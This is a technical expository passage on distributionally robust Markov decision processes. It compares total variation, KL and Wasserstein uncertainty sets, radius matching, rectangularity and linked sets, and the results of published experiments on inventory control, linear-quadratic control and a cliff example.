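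The effect of a TV set depends on the problem. Its adversary does the most damage in the river example, but in the cliff example it damages both actions almost equally, which gives the agent little reason to switch.

### Outcomes that the nominal model rules out

The safe-or-risky decision shows how the support restriction works. The safe action yields 0.10, and the risky one is worth taking if its success probability exceeds 0.55. The next table gives the critical radius as the nominal probability of failure shrinks. Its last column uses KL in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)$.

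| Nominal probability of failure | TV | KL | KL with the arguments swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.44 | 1.39 | 0.54 |
| 0.001 | 0.449 | 2.42 | 0.590 |
| 0.0001 | 0.450 | 3.46 | 0.597 |
| 0 | 0.450 | none | 0.598 |

The KL radius needed to make the policy play safe rises by about 1.04 ($0.45\ln 10$) each time failure becomes ten times rarer. If the nominal probability of failure is zero, no KL radius is large enough, but a TV radius of 0.45 is, as is a $W_1$ radius of 0.45 times the distance between success and failure.

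*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of the wider field, says an adversary "suppresses" an outcome if it reduces a positive probability to zero, and "pops" one if it gives a positive probability to an outcome that had none. Variation distance permits both, while KL permits only suppression. KL with its arguments swapped permits only popping, so the adversary must leave some probability on every outcome in the nominal model. *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty* (2023) notes that different papers define the KL ball in different directions and that the two versions are not equivalent. A reader who sees only "KL ball, radius 1" therefore cannot tell whether the policy has any protection against unrecorded failures.

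KL sets exclude new outcomes, which helps when the designer knows what can happen, for example that ten coins cannot show eleven heads. Neufeld and Sester, who use Wasserstein balls themselves, accept that KL can be the better choice when one is confident about the support. A TV adversary that can add any new outcome may put a robot on the far side of a locked door or make a battery recharge itself. The designer can also keep TV or $W_1$ and restrict the set by hand to physically possible states. This takes more work, but the set can then include possible outcomes that have not yet been observed.

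The same restriction can exclude a real risk when the support is estimated from a small sample. Suppose the delivery robot's shortcut really wrecks one robot in five, which is enough to make the detour better, and the designer has records of ten crossings. There is an 11 per cent chance that none of the ten ended in a wreck. In that case the estimated model gives a wreck zero probability, and a KL-robust robot takes the shortcut at every radius. With a TV ball, the robot switches to the detour once the radius exceeds one sixth.

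A common remedy is to add a few imaginary observations to the data so that no probability is exactly zero. Adding one wreck and one safe return to the ten safe crossings gives a nominal wreck probability of 1 in 12 and a critical KL radius of 0.036. Adding half an observation of each gives 1 in 22 and a critical radius of 0.103. Both conventions are defensible, but the second makes the critical radius almost three times as large. The remedy lets the policy become cautious, but the radius at which it does so depends largely on which imaginary observations the designer adds.

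The restriction is most severe when states are continuous. If the nominal model predicts that a robot arm will stop exactly 100 centimetres from the wall and it stops at 101, the KL divergence is infinite and the TV distance is 1, its largest possible value, whereas the $W_1$ distance is one centimetre. A KL ball of any finite radius around a deterministic simulator contains only the simulator. A KL ball around a list of recorded measurements contains only reweighted versions of that list. Shen, Xu and Zavlanos (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, add that this rules out estimating the radius by splitting the data into two halves and measuring the divergence between them, because the divergence may be infinite if either half contains a value that the other lacks.

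TV sets create a problem when the agent learns by trial and error in the nominal system. The TV adversary can send the agent to states that the nominal system never reaches, so the robust value depends on states the agent cannot learn about. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) calls this problem support shift and removes it by assuming that the lowest robust value is zero. In the TV formula, only the term $\min_y f(y)$ refers to unvisited states. If that term is known to be zero, the rest is an average the agent can estimate from its own experience.

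A stricter version of the assumption requires failure states that the agent can never leave and where it receives no reward, like that of the wrecked delivery robot. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) needs this stricter version only for TV. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) defends the zero-value assumption as reasonable for many large problems, for instance when a game can end at any step. The assumption is harder to justify when failure brings a penalty as well as the loss of future reward. In the crossing example, the river has a value of −20, and an agent that assumed a minimum of zero would compute a worst-case value of 42.4 instead of 40.4.

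### The ground distance decides what counts as near

Choosing the ground distance gives the designer of a $W_1$ ball a good deal of control. Zhu and colleagues suggest distances that fit the task, such as how far a robot's joints have to travel, the length of the shortest path through a building, or a distance between learned representations of images. They also list a misspecified ground distance among the choices that can make a transport method fail.

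Suppose a stairwell lies 0.2 metres from a robot's path, behind a wall, and the shortest route to it is ten metres long. An adversary that puts the robot in the stairwell with probability 0.5 shifts the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 if the ground metric is straight-line distance, and 5 if it is path length. The straight-line ball makes the robot too cautious about a danger that the wall prevents. If there is no wall, the path-length ball leaves the robot too exposed to the stairs.

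In the ice example, the $W_1$ adversary moved no probability to the river because it was ten units from home. If the shortcut runs along the bank, the designer might reasonably set that distance to one unit. Moving probability to the river then lowers the value by 70 per unit, and the robust value falls from 45.4 to 40.4, the same as under TV. TV is the special case of $W_1$ in which every pair of different outcomes is one unit apart.

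The shape of the distance function matters as well as its scale. Shen and colleagues weight each move by its squared distance, so a shift of ten units counts a hundred times as much as a shift of one. This makes distant disasters harder to reach but leaves room for many small shifts. The radius's numerical value also depends on the unit, so a radius of 1 metre becomes 100 when distances are in centimetres.

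A distance that ignores how close outcomes are can be just as misleading. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) gives the example of a greyscale photograph with 256 possible shades, where neighbouring shades look almost the same. KL and related divergences compare how common each shade is in two images but not how close the shades are, so a slight change of contrast that moves many pixels to nearby shades may register as a large change.

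Shen and colleagues compare two shifts in a patient population, both with a KL divergence of 0.21 from the original. The shift towards fewer high-risk patients has a transport distance of 2.07, while the other, which is more similar to the original, has a distance of 1.42. This shows that KL does not account for geometry, but it is a weaker argument about robust policies than it may seem, because transport distance doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones either, and a favourable shift does not affect the robust policy.

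### Matching the radii

Huang and colleagues warn that equal radii under different measures need not describe comparable perturbations. An experiment that gives a TV ball and a KL ball the same radius therefore compares two arbitrary amounts of caution. The TV distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a KL ball of radius $\rho$ fits inside a TV ball of radius $\sqrt{\rho/2}$. On the eleven counts of the coin game, where neighbours are 1 apart and the extremes 10 apart, $W_1$ is between one and ten times the TV distance. These bounds are too loose to match two sets, and no inequality bounds KL by TV, because moving a tiny probability to a previously impossible outcome barely changes the TV distance but can make the KL divergence infinite.

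One practical way to set the radii is to choose a model that the policy should withstand and give each ball the smallest radius that contains it. If the policy in the coin game should withstand coins that land heads with probability 0.4, the required radii around the fair coins are 0.256 for TV, 0.201 for KL and 1 for $W_1$. When only the next payoff counts, the TV and KL agents give up the bets from states 4 and 6 and keep the rest, while the $W_1$ agent bets only from states 0, 1, 9 and 10. With fair coins, the TV and KL agents each earn 0.253 per throw and the $W_1$ agent earns 0.021.

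The TV and KL policies match the policy of an agent that considers only coins between 0.4 and 0.6, so the non-binomial distributions in these two balls don't change the policy. The $W_1$ ball has to be larger because a bias of 0.1 shifts the whole distribution by one head on average. TV and KL therefore do better in the coin game, but the cliff example shows that $W_1$ can do better when the distance to the danger matters.

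Another method is to give each set the same chance of containing the true distribution. For KL and other smooth divergences, *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives the radius

$$r=\frac{\phi''(1)}{2n}\,\chi^2_{m-1,\,1-\alpha},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations, $m$ the number of possible outcomes and $1-\alpha$ the desired confidence. The factor $\phi''(1)$ depends on the divergence and is 1 for KL and 2 for chi-square. The last factor is a quantile of the chi-square distribution, which a statistical table supplies. For eleven counts and 95 per cent confidence it is 18.3, so 100 throws give a KL radius of 0.092. If the observed frequencies match fair coins, the agent needs about 293 throws before the radius drops below 0.031 and it accepts the upward bet from 4.

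The formula is a large-sample approximation, and 100 throws are too few for it to be reliable here because the expected number of throws with no heads is only 0.1. The formula does not apply to TV, whose defining function has a kink at 1 and therefore no second derivative there. For TV and $W_1$, the designer can simulate many samples from the nominal model and measure how far their frequencies typically differ from it.

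A TV radius also matches a given KL radius for only one nominal distribution. With two outcomes and 100 observations, the formula gives a KL radius of 0.019. If the nominal success rate is 0.60, the adversary can lower it to about 0.503, so the matching TV radius is 0.097. If the nominal rate is 0.99, the adversary can lower it only to 0.965 with the same KL radius, and the matching TV radius is 0.025. A designer who replaces one measure with the other throughout an MDP therefore has to convert the radius separately for each state and action.

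The designer can also choose each set's radius so that all the sets lower the value of a reference action by the same amount. For the ice crossing, lowering the value by 2 requires a radius of about 0.029 in TV, 0.021 in KL, 0.053 in chi-square and 0.1 in $W_1$. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study how fast the worst-case value changes as the radius increases from zero. For TV, the rate depends on the difference between the best and worst outcomes. For smooth divergences such as KL, the change is proportional to the standard deviation of the outcomes times the square root of the radius. For $W_1$, the rate depends on how steeply the value drops between outcomes when the adversary can move probability from one to the other.

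One proposal is to choose the measure according to the kind of sensitivity the designer wants to control. Suppose one gamble pays 10 or −100 with equal probability, and another pays −100 once in a thousand times and 10 otherwise. Their ranges are the same, but their standard deviations are 55 and 3.5. A TV radius of 0.01 lowers the value of each gamble by 1.1. A KL radius of 0.01 makes an agent far more cautious about the even gamble, lowering its value by 7.8. It lowers the value of the other gamble by only 0.8, even though the worst case in the KL ball makes the rare disaster about eight times as likely.

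## Why does caution grow when many decisions are chained?

A radius that seems harmless for one decision can make a policy very cautious over a long sequence, because the adversary can use it again at every step. Suppose a robot must choose between an exit worth 0.85 for certain and a ten-step corridor. In the corridor, it survives each step with nominal probability 0.99 and receives a reward of 1 at the end. Without discounting, the corridor is worth $0.99^{10}=0.904$, so the nominal policy enters it.

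With a TV ball of radius 0.01 around each step's transition distribution, the adversary can lower each survival probability to 0.98. The corridor's robust value is then $0.98^{10}=0.817$, and the robust policy takes the exit. The table gives the values for corridors of other lengths.

| Steps | Nominal value | Robust value if every step may be bad | Robust value if only one step may be bad |
|---|---|---|---|
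| 1 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 5 | 0.951 | 0.904 | 0.941 |
| 8 | 0.923 | 0.851 | 0.913 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.817 | 0.895 |
| 16 | 0.851 | 0.724 | 0.843 |

The same radius doesn't change the choice in a one-step corridor. But the nominal policy accepts corridors of up to 16 steps, and the robust policy only up to eight.

A long corridor is also riskier under the nominal model, so a fairer comparison holds the nominal value fixed. A single step with a survival probability of 0.904 has a critical radius of 0.054. Ten steps with a survival probability of 0.99 each have about the same nominal value, but their critical radius is 0.0061 per step, about a ninth as large. For small radii, the value of an $n$-step corridor falls by about $n\,0.99^{n-1}\rho$, so the loss grows almost in proportion to the number of steps.

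The set is rectangular, so the adversary can make all ten steps bad at once. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, object that this rarely happens in practice. If only one step may be bad, the corridor's robust value is 0.895 and the robot enters. The adversary needs seven bad steps to push the value below 0.85. If each step independently has a 0.1 probability of being bad, seven or more bad steps occur in about one in 110,000 corridors.

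That figure depends heavily on the steps being independent. If frost covers the whole corridor, all ten steps are bad together. A designer who gives frost a one-in-ten chance therefore has good reason to keep the model with ten bad steps in the uncertainty set.

Length alone does not make a policy cautious. Suppose the exit led to a second corridor with the same ten survival probabilities and a reward of 0.94. Its nominal value would again be 0.85, but its robust value would be 0.768, and the robot would choose the first corridor at any radius applied to both. The original exit has the higher robust value because it avoids all ten uncertain steps. In the coin game, betting and sitting out lead to the same later throws, so later rounds raised the critical radii.

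### The discount factor

In problems without a fixed end, the discount factor determines how many steps count. Let $V$ be the value of a policy under the nominal model and $V'$ its value under a model within TV distance $\rho$ at every state and action. Changing one transition alters the expected next value by at most $\rho$ times the gap between the highest and lowest values of $V$. Any difference in later values carries over to the present, reduced by a factor of $\gamma$. Adding up these effects gives

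$$\max_s|V(s)-V'(s)|\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\rho\,\big(\max_s V(s)-\min_s V(s)\big).$$

The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 9 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 99 for 0.99. This is an upper limit on the loss, and many policies lose less.

The delivery robot shows how the critical radius changes. Suppose the icy shortcut wrecks it with nominal probability 0.01, and the shortcut's nominal value is 10 per cent higher than that of a detour whose value is certain. The shortcut's value is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma+\gamma q)$, where $q$ is the wreck probability, so the critical radius is

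$$\rho_c=\frac{0.1\,(1-\gamma+0.01\gamma)}{\gamma}.$$

| Discount factor | Expected number of trips | Critical TV radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.012 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.0020 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 0.0011 |

The critical radius is roughly 0.1 divided by the expected number of trips, which depends on the daily chance $1-\gamma$ that the contract ends. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the radius levels off near 0.001 because, even without discounting, a wreck would end the trips after about 100 days on average. Raising the discount factor to make an agent more far-sighted may therefore also make it much more cautious, even if the uncertainty set stays the same.

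### Opposite bets judged under different models

Separate adversaries can also make a policy refuse two bets even though no single model makes both unfavourable. In the coin game, the agent protected against all coins from 0.4 to 0.6 gives up both the upward bet from 4 and the downward bet from 6, because the rectangular adversary uses the 0.4 coins against one bet and the 0.6 coins against the other.

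If the same coins are used throughout, this caution has no benefit. The nominal policy makes both bets and earns more than the robust one at every heads probability from 0.4 to 0.6, because a bias that worsens one bet improves the other.

The conflict can also arise within one state. Suppose a trader can stock umbrellas, stock ice cream or stay at home. Umbrellas earn 1.5 if it rains and lose 1 if it doesn't, and ice cream does the reverse. The chance of rain lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Each product has a worst-case value of $-0.25$, so with a set that is rectangular in state and action, the trader stays at home. With a set that is rectangular in state only, one rain probability applies to both products, so the trader can toss a coin to choose between them and expect to earn 0.25 whatever the chance of rain.

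In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) say that linking actions in this way limits conservatism and typically improves performance, for example when the set comes from data. Their sets give the adversary a total budget in each state, which it divides among the actions. Their algorithms are often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP. However, such a set would not help with the two bets in the coin game, because the agent makes them in different states.

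### Limiting the number of bad steps

Mannor, Mebel and Xu give each state a nominal distribution and its own uncertainty set, but link the states by allowing at most $D$ of them to depart from their nominal distributions. Setting $D=0$ gives the nominal problem, and setting $D$ to the number of states gives the rectangular one.

They also provide a rule for choosing $D$. If state $s$ deviates with probability $\alpha_s$, independently of the others, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the number of deviating states is no more than

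$$\sum_s\alpha_s+\tfrac13\ln\tfrac1\delta\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{18\sum_s\alpha_s}{\ln(1/\delta)}}\right).$$

For ten steps that each deviate with probability 0.1, the bound at 95 per cent confidence is 4.6, so the designer can set $D=4$. The corridor's robust value is then 0.868, and the robot enters. For a hundred such steps the bound is 18.8, so the share of steps that may be bad drops from 40 per cent to 18 per cent. The rectangular set allows every step to be bad at either length, so if the deviations are independent, it becomes more pessimistic as the chain grows.

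The difficulty of the computation depends on when the adversary chooses. If it must fix the deviating states in advance, finding the best policy is NP-hard, even when each state's set is just a line segment between two points. It becomes tractable if only the rewards are uncertain and each state's set is simple enough. The problem with uncertain transitions is also tractable if the adversary can wait to see where the agent goes and the agent observes each deviation after it happens. Mannor and colleagues solve this adaptive version by working backwards from the last step. If the adversary has $d\ge 1$ deviations left, the value is

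$$v_t(s,d)=\max_a\min\Big\{Q_t(s,a,d,\hat P),\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P_s}Q_t(s,a,d-1,P)\Big\},$$

where $Q_t(s,a,d,P)$ is the reward plus the expected later value when $P$ governs the transition and $d$ deviations remain. The adversary either keeps the nominal distribution or uses up a deviation. The computation needs $D+1$ copies of each state, so the extra work grows in proportion to $D$.

An adaptive adversary is stronger than one that must choose in advance. Suppose a corridor leads at random to one of two equally likely halls. The robot survives a hall with probability 0.99 normally and 0.5 if the hall is bad, and the adversary can make only one hall bad. If the adversary must choose the hall in advance, the value of entering the corridor is $\tfrac12\times0.99+\tfrac12\times0.5=0.745$. An adaptive adversary makes whichever hall the robot enters bad, so the value is 0.5. If an exit is worth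 0.7, the robot enters the corridor in the first case and leaves in the second. The adaptive version, which is the easy one to solve, therefore also produces the more cautious policy.

The agent must be able to count the deviations to carry out the computed policy. Mannor and colleagues justify the assumption that it can observe them with a helicopter route, where the pilot can see whether a storm has occurred. The assumption is harder to justify in the ten-step corridor, because surviving one step gives almost no evidence of whether the survival probability was 0.99 or 0.98. Grand-Clément calls it a significant departure from the usual robust MDP, in which the agent sees only states and actions.

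*Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty*, by Mannor, Mebel and Xu, generalises the idea. In a k-rectangular set, whatever the adversary has done so far, there are at most $k$ possible sets of models for any group of remaining states. The limited-deviation set has $k=D+1$, since only the number of remaining deviations matters. Some other sets satisfy the condition only for a very large $k$, which makes the enlarged problem very large too. The agent still has to observe the adversary's past choices.

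### Shared factors

Another way to link states is to let them depend on the same unknown factors. The transitions of a patient between several health states, for example, may all depend on the patient's genes. *Robust Markov Decision Process*, by Vineet Goyal and Julien Grand-Clément, writes each transition distribution as a weighted average

$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\,w_i,$$

where the weights $u_{sa}$ are known and the factors $w_1,\dots,w_r$ are uncertain distributions over next states. If the factors can vary together in any way, this form can represent every uncertainty set, so nothing becomes easier. If each factor varies separately, the set is called r-rectangular. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for such sets and shows that a deterministic policy is enough.

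Goyal and Grand-Clément compared factor sets with sets that are rectangular in state only, using two small problems. In the first, the agent decides when to repair a machine with eight stages of wear. In the second, a doctor chooses among three drug doses for a patient who may die. The results below are for the largest deviation they tried, which let individual probabilities in the model change by up to 0.09. Scores are scaled so that 100 is the nominal policy's return under the nominal model.

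| | Machine, factor set | Machine, state-rectangular set | Patient, factor set | Patient, state-rectangular set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal policy, worst case in the set | 90.0 | 85.5 | 35.6 | 31.5 |
| Robust policy, worst case in the set | 90.0 | 86.6 | 36.6 | 38.7 |
| Robust policy, nominal model | 100.0 | 97.8 | 92.9 | 89.6 |
| Robust policy, mean over 10,000 random models | 97.6 | 95.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 |

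In the machine problem, the robust policy for the factor set is the same as the nominal policy. With the state-rectangular set, the agent gives up 2.2 points under the nominal model to gain 1.1 in the worst case. In the patient problem, the state-rectangular set raises the worst case by much more, 7.2 points, but its policy does considerably worse on the random models. Those models were drawn uniformly from all models that change no probability by more than 0.09, so they test average performance under small errors rather than protection against a particular danger.

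A later result makes it doubtful that linking the states reduces caution, although the experiments seem to show that it does. Grand-Clément proves that if rewards do not depend on the next state, as in both problems, a factor set gives every stationary policy the same worst-case return as the smallest set rectangular in state and action that contains it. The adversary lowers the return most by making each factor favour next states with low values. Those values do not depend on where the agent came from, so the same version of the factor is worst for every state and action that uses it, and linking them does not constrain the adversary's worst choice.

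The difference in caution must therefore come from which distributions the two sets allow, including how much the probabilities can change. In the factor set, the absolute changes in the probabilities for one action add up to at most $0.09\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of states. In the other set, the limit is $0.09\sqrt{SA}$ for all $A$ actions together, and the adversary can apply all of it to the action that a deterministic policy uses. The probabilities for that action can then change 1.4 times as much as in the factor set for the machine, which has two actions, and 1.7 times as much for the patient, which has three. The comparison does not separate the effect of linking from the effect of a larger radius.

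In the simpler corridor example, if one unknown survival probability between 0.98 and 1 governs all ten steps, its worst value is 0.98 at every step, so the robust value is again 0.817. A shared cause reduces caution only if it has conflicting effects in different states, as the bias of the coins does. The coin game with one fixed set of coins is a factor set with a single factor, but the theorem does not apply to it because its payoffs depend on the next count.

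When rewards do depend on the next state, the computational advantage also disappears. Grand-Clément proves that evaluating a fixed policy can then be NP-hard even with one factor, and that the best policy may need memory. The same unknown distribution produces both the current state and the next one, so the return contains products of unknown probabilities. The adversary therefore cannot minimise it state by state.

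### Why general sets are hard

The difficulty can arise even when the agent has no choices to make. In a proof by Grand-Clément, the agent can be pictured as a traveller who moves among $n$ towns joined by one-way roads and earns 1 for each day spent in the home town. The uncertainty set contains every model that uses only these roads and in which the probabilities of entering any given town add up to 1. The adversary chooses a model from this set to keep the traveller away from home for as long as possible.

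The average time between visits home cannot exceed $n$ days, so the return is at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. The adversary can achieve this minimum exactly when some tour visits every town once before returning home. Computing the robust value is therefore NP-hard, because it would reveal whether such a tour exists, which is the NP-hard Hamiltonian cycle problem. The set is convex and its constraints are simple, but the constraints link the towns, so the adversary's choice of roads out of one town limits its choices elsewhere.

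*Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) examines which uncertainty sets avoid this problem. According to Ho and colleagues, it shows that the two rectangular kinds are essentially the only ones that allow a general state-by-state solution without restrictions on the rewards. A designer who links the states to reduce caution must therefore either use a special structure, such as observable deviations, or accept an approximation.

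### Fixed and changing adversaries

Linking the states also assumes that the unknown model stays fixed. Grand-Clément shows that if the adversary can choose a new model at every step after seeing the state, a linked set gives the same worst-case return as the smallest state-rectangular set that contains it. In the coin game, an adversary who could swap the coins after seeing each count would use the 0.4 coins at 4 and the 0.6 coins at 6, so refusing both bets would be sensible. If the set is already rectangular in state and action, letting the model change does not affect the robust value or the best policy. A designer who uses such a set therefore accepts the caution needed to protect against a changing model, even if the real error is fixed.

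An adversary that must choose a model before seeing the state can still gain much by changing the model between steps. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent with no choices is always in one of two places and earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. One model always sends it to the first place, another always sends it to the second, and the uncertainty set contains both models and their mixtures. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst fixed mixture gives a return of about 5.0 out of a possible 10. If the adversary alternates between the two models, it can make the agent move at every step, which reduces the return to zero.

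The agent can learn if the model stays fixed. In the earlier problem, two possible models swap the outcomes of two actions. With a discount factor of 0.9, tossing a coin at every decision guarantees 2.37, while tossing it once and learning from the result guarantees 4.29, out of a possible 4.74. If the adversary can switch models at each decision, past outcomes don't help predict the next one, and the guarantee drops back to 2.37.

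*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) examines 36 combinations of what the agent and the adversary may remember and which choices they may make. The robust Bellman equation fails in cases where the agent can learn something about the worst-case adversary. For fixed adversaries of this kind, the paper proposes a policy that explores and adapts, and proves that it approaches optimal performance as the discount factor approaches 1.

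They also warn that an overly strong adversary leads to impractical and overly cautious behaviour. Whether a changing adversary is too strong depends on the source of the error. A wrong estimate of how fast a machine wears out stays wrong in the same way each day, so an agent can learn from it, whereas wind changes between flights. Wang and colleagues recommend an adversary that can react to the whole history when hidden variables affect the real system, because the system's transitions will then seem to the agent to depend on the past.

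## Which set serves best when the deployed system differs from the nominal model?

To test whether caution helps when the nominal model is wrong, researchers usually train policies with different uncertainty sets, change the system, and compare the returns. Which policy performs best depends on the distance measure, but also on the radius of each set and the change the researchers choose.

### Reordering stock

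Neufeld and Sester compare KL and $W_1$ sets on an inventory problem from *Distributionally Robust Q-Learning* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022). At each step, a firm sees how many items it has in stock and decides how many to order before random demand arrives. It pays to hold stock and pays a fixed cost for each order. In the nominal model, every level of demand up to the maximum is equally likely. The table gives the number of items ordered under each policy.

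| Items in stock | Nominal | KL | $W_1$, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nominal policy restocks to 8 items when stock is at most 2. The KL policy restocks to 7 when stock is at most 4. The $W_1$ policy restocks when stock is at most 3, usually to 8 but to 7 from a stock of 2. If costs depend only on the stock after ordering and on whether the firm orders, the best target should be the same at every stock level where it orders, so the target of 7 probably reflects a near-tie or a small training error.

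The cautious agent in the coin game sat out, but the firm can't avoid risk that way, because ordering little risks a shortage and ordering a lot risks unsold goods. Caution here means a different ordering rule, and it isn't obvious in advance whether the firm should order more or less. Suppose a firm trades for one day, with demand spread evenly between 0 and 10. It pays $h$ for each unsold item and $p$ for each item it is short. The best nominal order is $10p/(h+p)$. If an adversary can choose any demand from 0 to 10, an order of $y$ has a worst-case cost of $hy$ for unsold goods and $p(10-y)$ for a shortage. The best robust order makes these two costs equal, so it is also $10p/(h+p)$.

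Neufeld and Sester then ran the three rules for 100,000 steps with a perturbed demand distribution. They held one of the distribution's two parameters, $b$, at 1 and varied the other, $m$. The $W_1$ rule had lower costs than the KL rule at every $m$ they tried except 5 and 6. They also found that the robust rules could beat the nominal one.

This doesn't show that $W_1$ sets are better in general. Neufeld and Sester took the KL rule from the earlier paper and chose a $W_1$ radius of 1 themselves, and they report no attempt to match the two radii. Radii under different distance measures have no common unit, so the $W_1$ rule's advantage may come from its distance measure or from a radius that happened to suit the tested demand better.

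The coin game shows that comparing sets at unmatched radii can be misleading. All the balls there give up the bets in the same order, so the KL and $W_1$ agents differ only in how cautious they are. If the agents consider only the next payoff when they choose their bets, then at a radius of 0.4 the $W_1$ agent gives up only the bets from 4 and 6, while the KL agent also gives up those from 3 and 7. With fair coins, the $W_1$ agent earns about \$25,300 in 100,000 rounds and the KL agent about \$9,900. At a radius of 1.5, the KL agent earns more, about \$2,100 compared with about \$200, so a test at only one of these radii would favour a different set depending on which radius was used.

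A fairer comparison would train policies with each kind of set at many radii and record each policy's nominal and perturbed returns. One set does better than another if its policies have higher returns in the perturbed system for the same loss of nominal return.

### Controlling a noisy system

In *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2025) measure both the nominal loss and the worst-case gain over a range of radii. In linear-quadratic control, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, plus random noise. The controller sees only noisy measurements and tries to keep both the state and the control near zero, because the cost is the sum of their squares.

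The uncertainty sets contain distributions for the starting state, the noise in the system and the noise in the measurements. Taşkesen and colleagues use KL balls and balls in the 2-Wasserstein distance, which differs from $W_1$ in weighting each move by its squared distance and taking the square root of the total. They calculate two gaps:

- The nominal gap is the extra cost of the robust policy under the nominal distribution.
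- The worst-case gap is the amount by which the nominal policy's worst-case cost exceeds the robust policy's.

Taşkesen and colleagues increased the radius from 0 to 10 in ten random problems, each with two state variables and two time steps. With both kinds of ball, the worst-case gap grew large, while the nominal gap stayed close to zero. They call it surprising that the protection reduces nominal performance so little.

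One reason is that the controller's action varies continuously. A small change from the best nominal control worsens performance on the nominal model in proportion to the square of the change, so a little robustness barely affects that performance. The agent in the coin game can't bet slightly less. It can only skip the bet and give up its whole value.

The adversary can also do only a limited kind of harm. Taşkesen and colleagues prove that its best choice is Gaussian noise with mean zero and more variance than in the nominal model. Changing the variances affects only how much weight the controller gives each noisy measurement, and it would not affect the best control if the measurements were exact.

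The test system also needs very little control. Left alone, each state variable keeps only a tenth of its value from one step to the next, plus a tenth of the other variable's value in one of the two cases. A version with one variable and one step shows how much this matters. Let the starting state $x_0$ have variance $\sigma_x^2$, the measurement noise $\sigma_v^2$ and the system noise $w$ variance $\sigma_w^2$. The controller applies $u=-g$ times its reading, the next state is $x_1=0.1x_0+u+w$, and the cost is $x_0^2+u^2+x_1^2$. The expected cost is

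$$1.01\,\sigma_x^2+\sigma_w^2-0.2\,g\,\sigma_x^2+2g^2(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_v^2),$$

and the best $g$ is

$$g=0.05\,\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_v^2}.$$

If all three variances are 1, the best $g$ is 0.025 and has a cost of 2.0075, compared with 2.01 for a controller that does nothing. The best $g$ lies between 0 and 0.05 whatever the variances are, so a robust controller's cost under the nominal model is at most about 0.12 per cent above the minimum, however large the radius of its uncertainty set.

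The same version suggests why the worst-case gap looks so much larger. Suppose the measurement noise has a nominal variance of 2 and the other variances are still 1. A 2-Wasserstein radius of 10 lets the adversary raise each standard deviation by 10. The robust policy then lowers the worst-case cost by about 0.028 and raises the nominal cost by about 0.0003, so the gain is more than 80 times the loss. But the worst-case cost is about 243 and the nominal cost about 2, so each change is between 0.01 and 0.02 per cent of the corresponding total. The full experiment has more variables and steps, so its numbers differ, but control has little influence there too. The result would be more informative for a system that drifts away from zero unless the controller acts.

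The experiment also doesn't show which kind of ball is better. For a single noise variable with a standard deviation of 1, a radius of 10 allows a standard deviation of 11 under the 2-Wasserstein distance but only about 4.9 under KL.

### A catastrophe with no nominal probability

Other experiments test a danger that the nominal model rules out. In *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, Ganguly and Křetínský (2026) consider one transition with five possible next states, including a fall from a cliff. Under the nominal model, the fall has zero probability and the expected value of the next state is 57.5. They calculate the worst case in each of three balls of radius 0.25.

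| Set | Worst-case value | Probability moved to the fall |
|---|---|---|
| $W_1$ | −345.0 | 0.40 |
| TV | −217.5 | 0.25 |
| KL | −3.4 | 0 |

The KL adversary can only reweight the four states other than the catastrophe, because it must stay within the nominal model's support. Ganguly and Křetínský conclude that only the Wasserstein adversary reaches the catastrophe, but their own table shows that the TV adversary moves a quarter of the probability there. The experiment therefore separates KL from the other two measures but gives no reason to prefer $W_1$ to TV.

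The $W_1$ value is lower than the TV value because some states in the example are less than one unit apart. With a budget of 0.25, the adversary moves 0.40 of the probability to the fall, over an average distance of at most 0.625 units. If every pair of states were at least one unit apart, the $W_1$ ball would lie inside the TV ball, and its worst-case value could not be lower than the TV value.

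The values differ widely, but they don't always lead to different actions. Suppose the agent can avoid the transition by taking a safe action with a fixed value. If the safe action is worth 20, all three agents take it. The KL agent does so without considering the fall, because reweighting the ordinary outcomes brings the risky action's value below 20. If the safe action is worth −100, the KL agent takes the risk and the other two refuse it. At −300, only the $W_1$ agent refuses. The KL restriction therefore changes the decision only when the safe action is worth less than −3.4.

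A companion paper, *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026), varies the disaster's loss instead. It compares the entropic value-at-risk, which is the worst expected loss over a KL ball, with the worst expected loss over a $W_1$ ball. The disaster again has zero nominal probability. When its loss is raised from 50 to 1,000, the KL measure doesn't change and the $W_1$ measure rises by 807.5.

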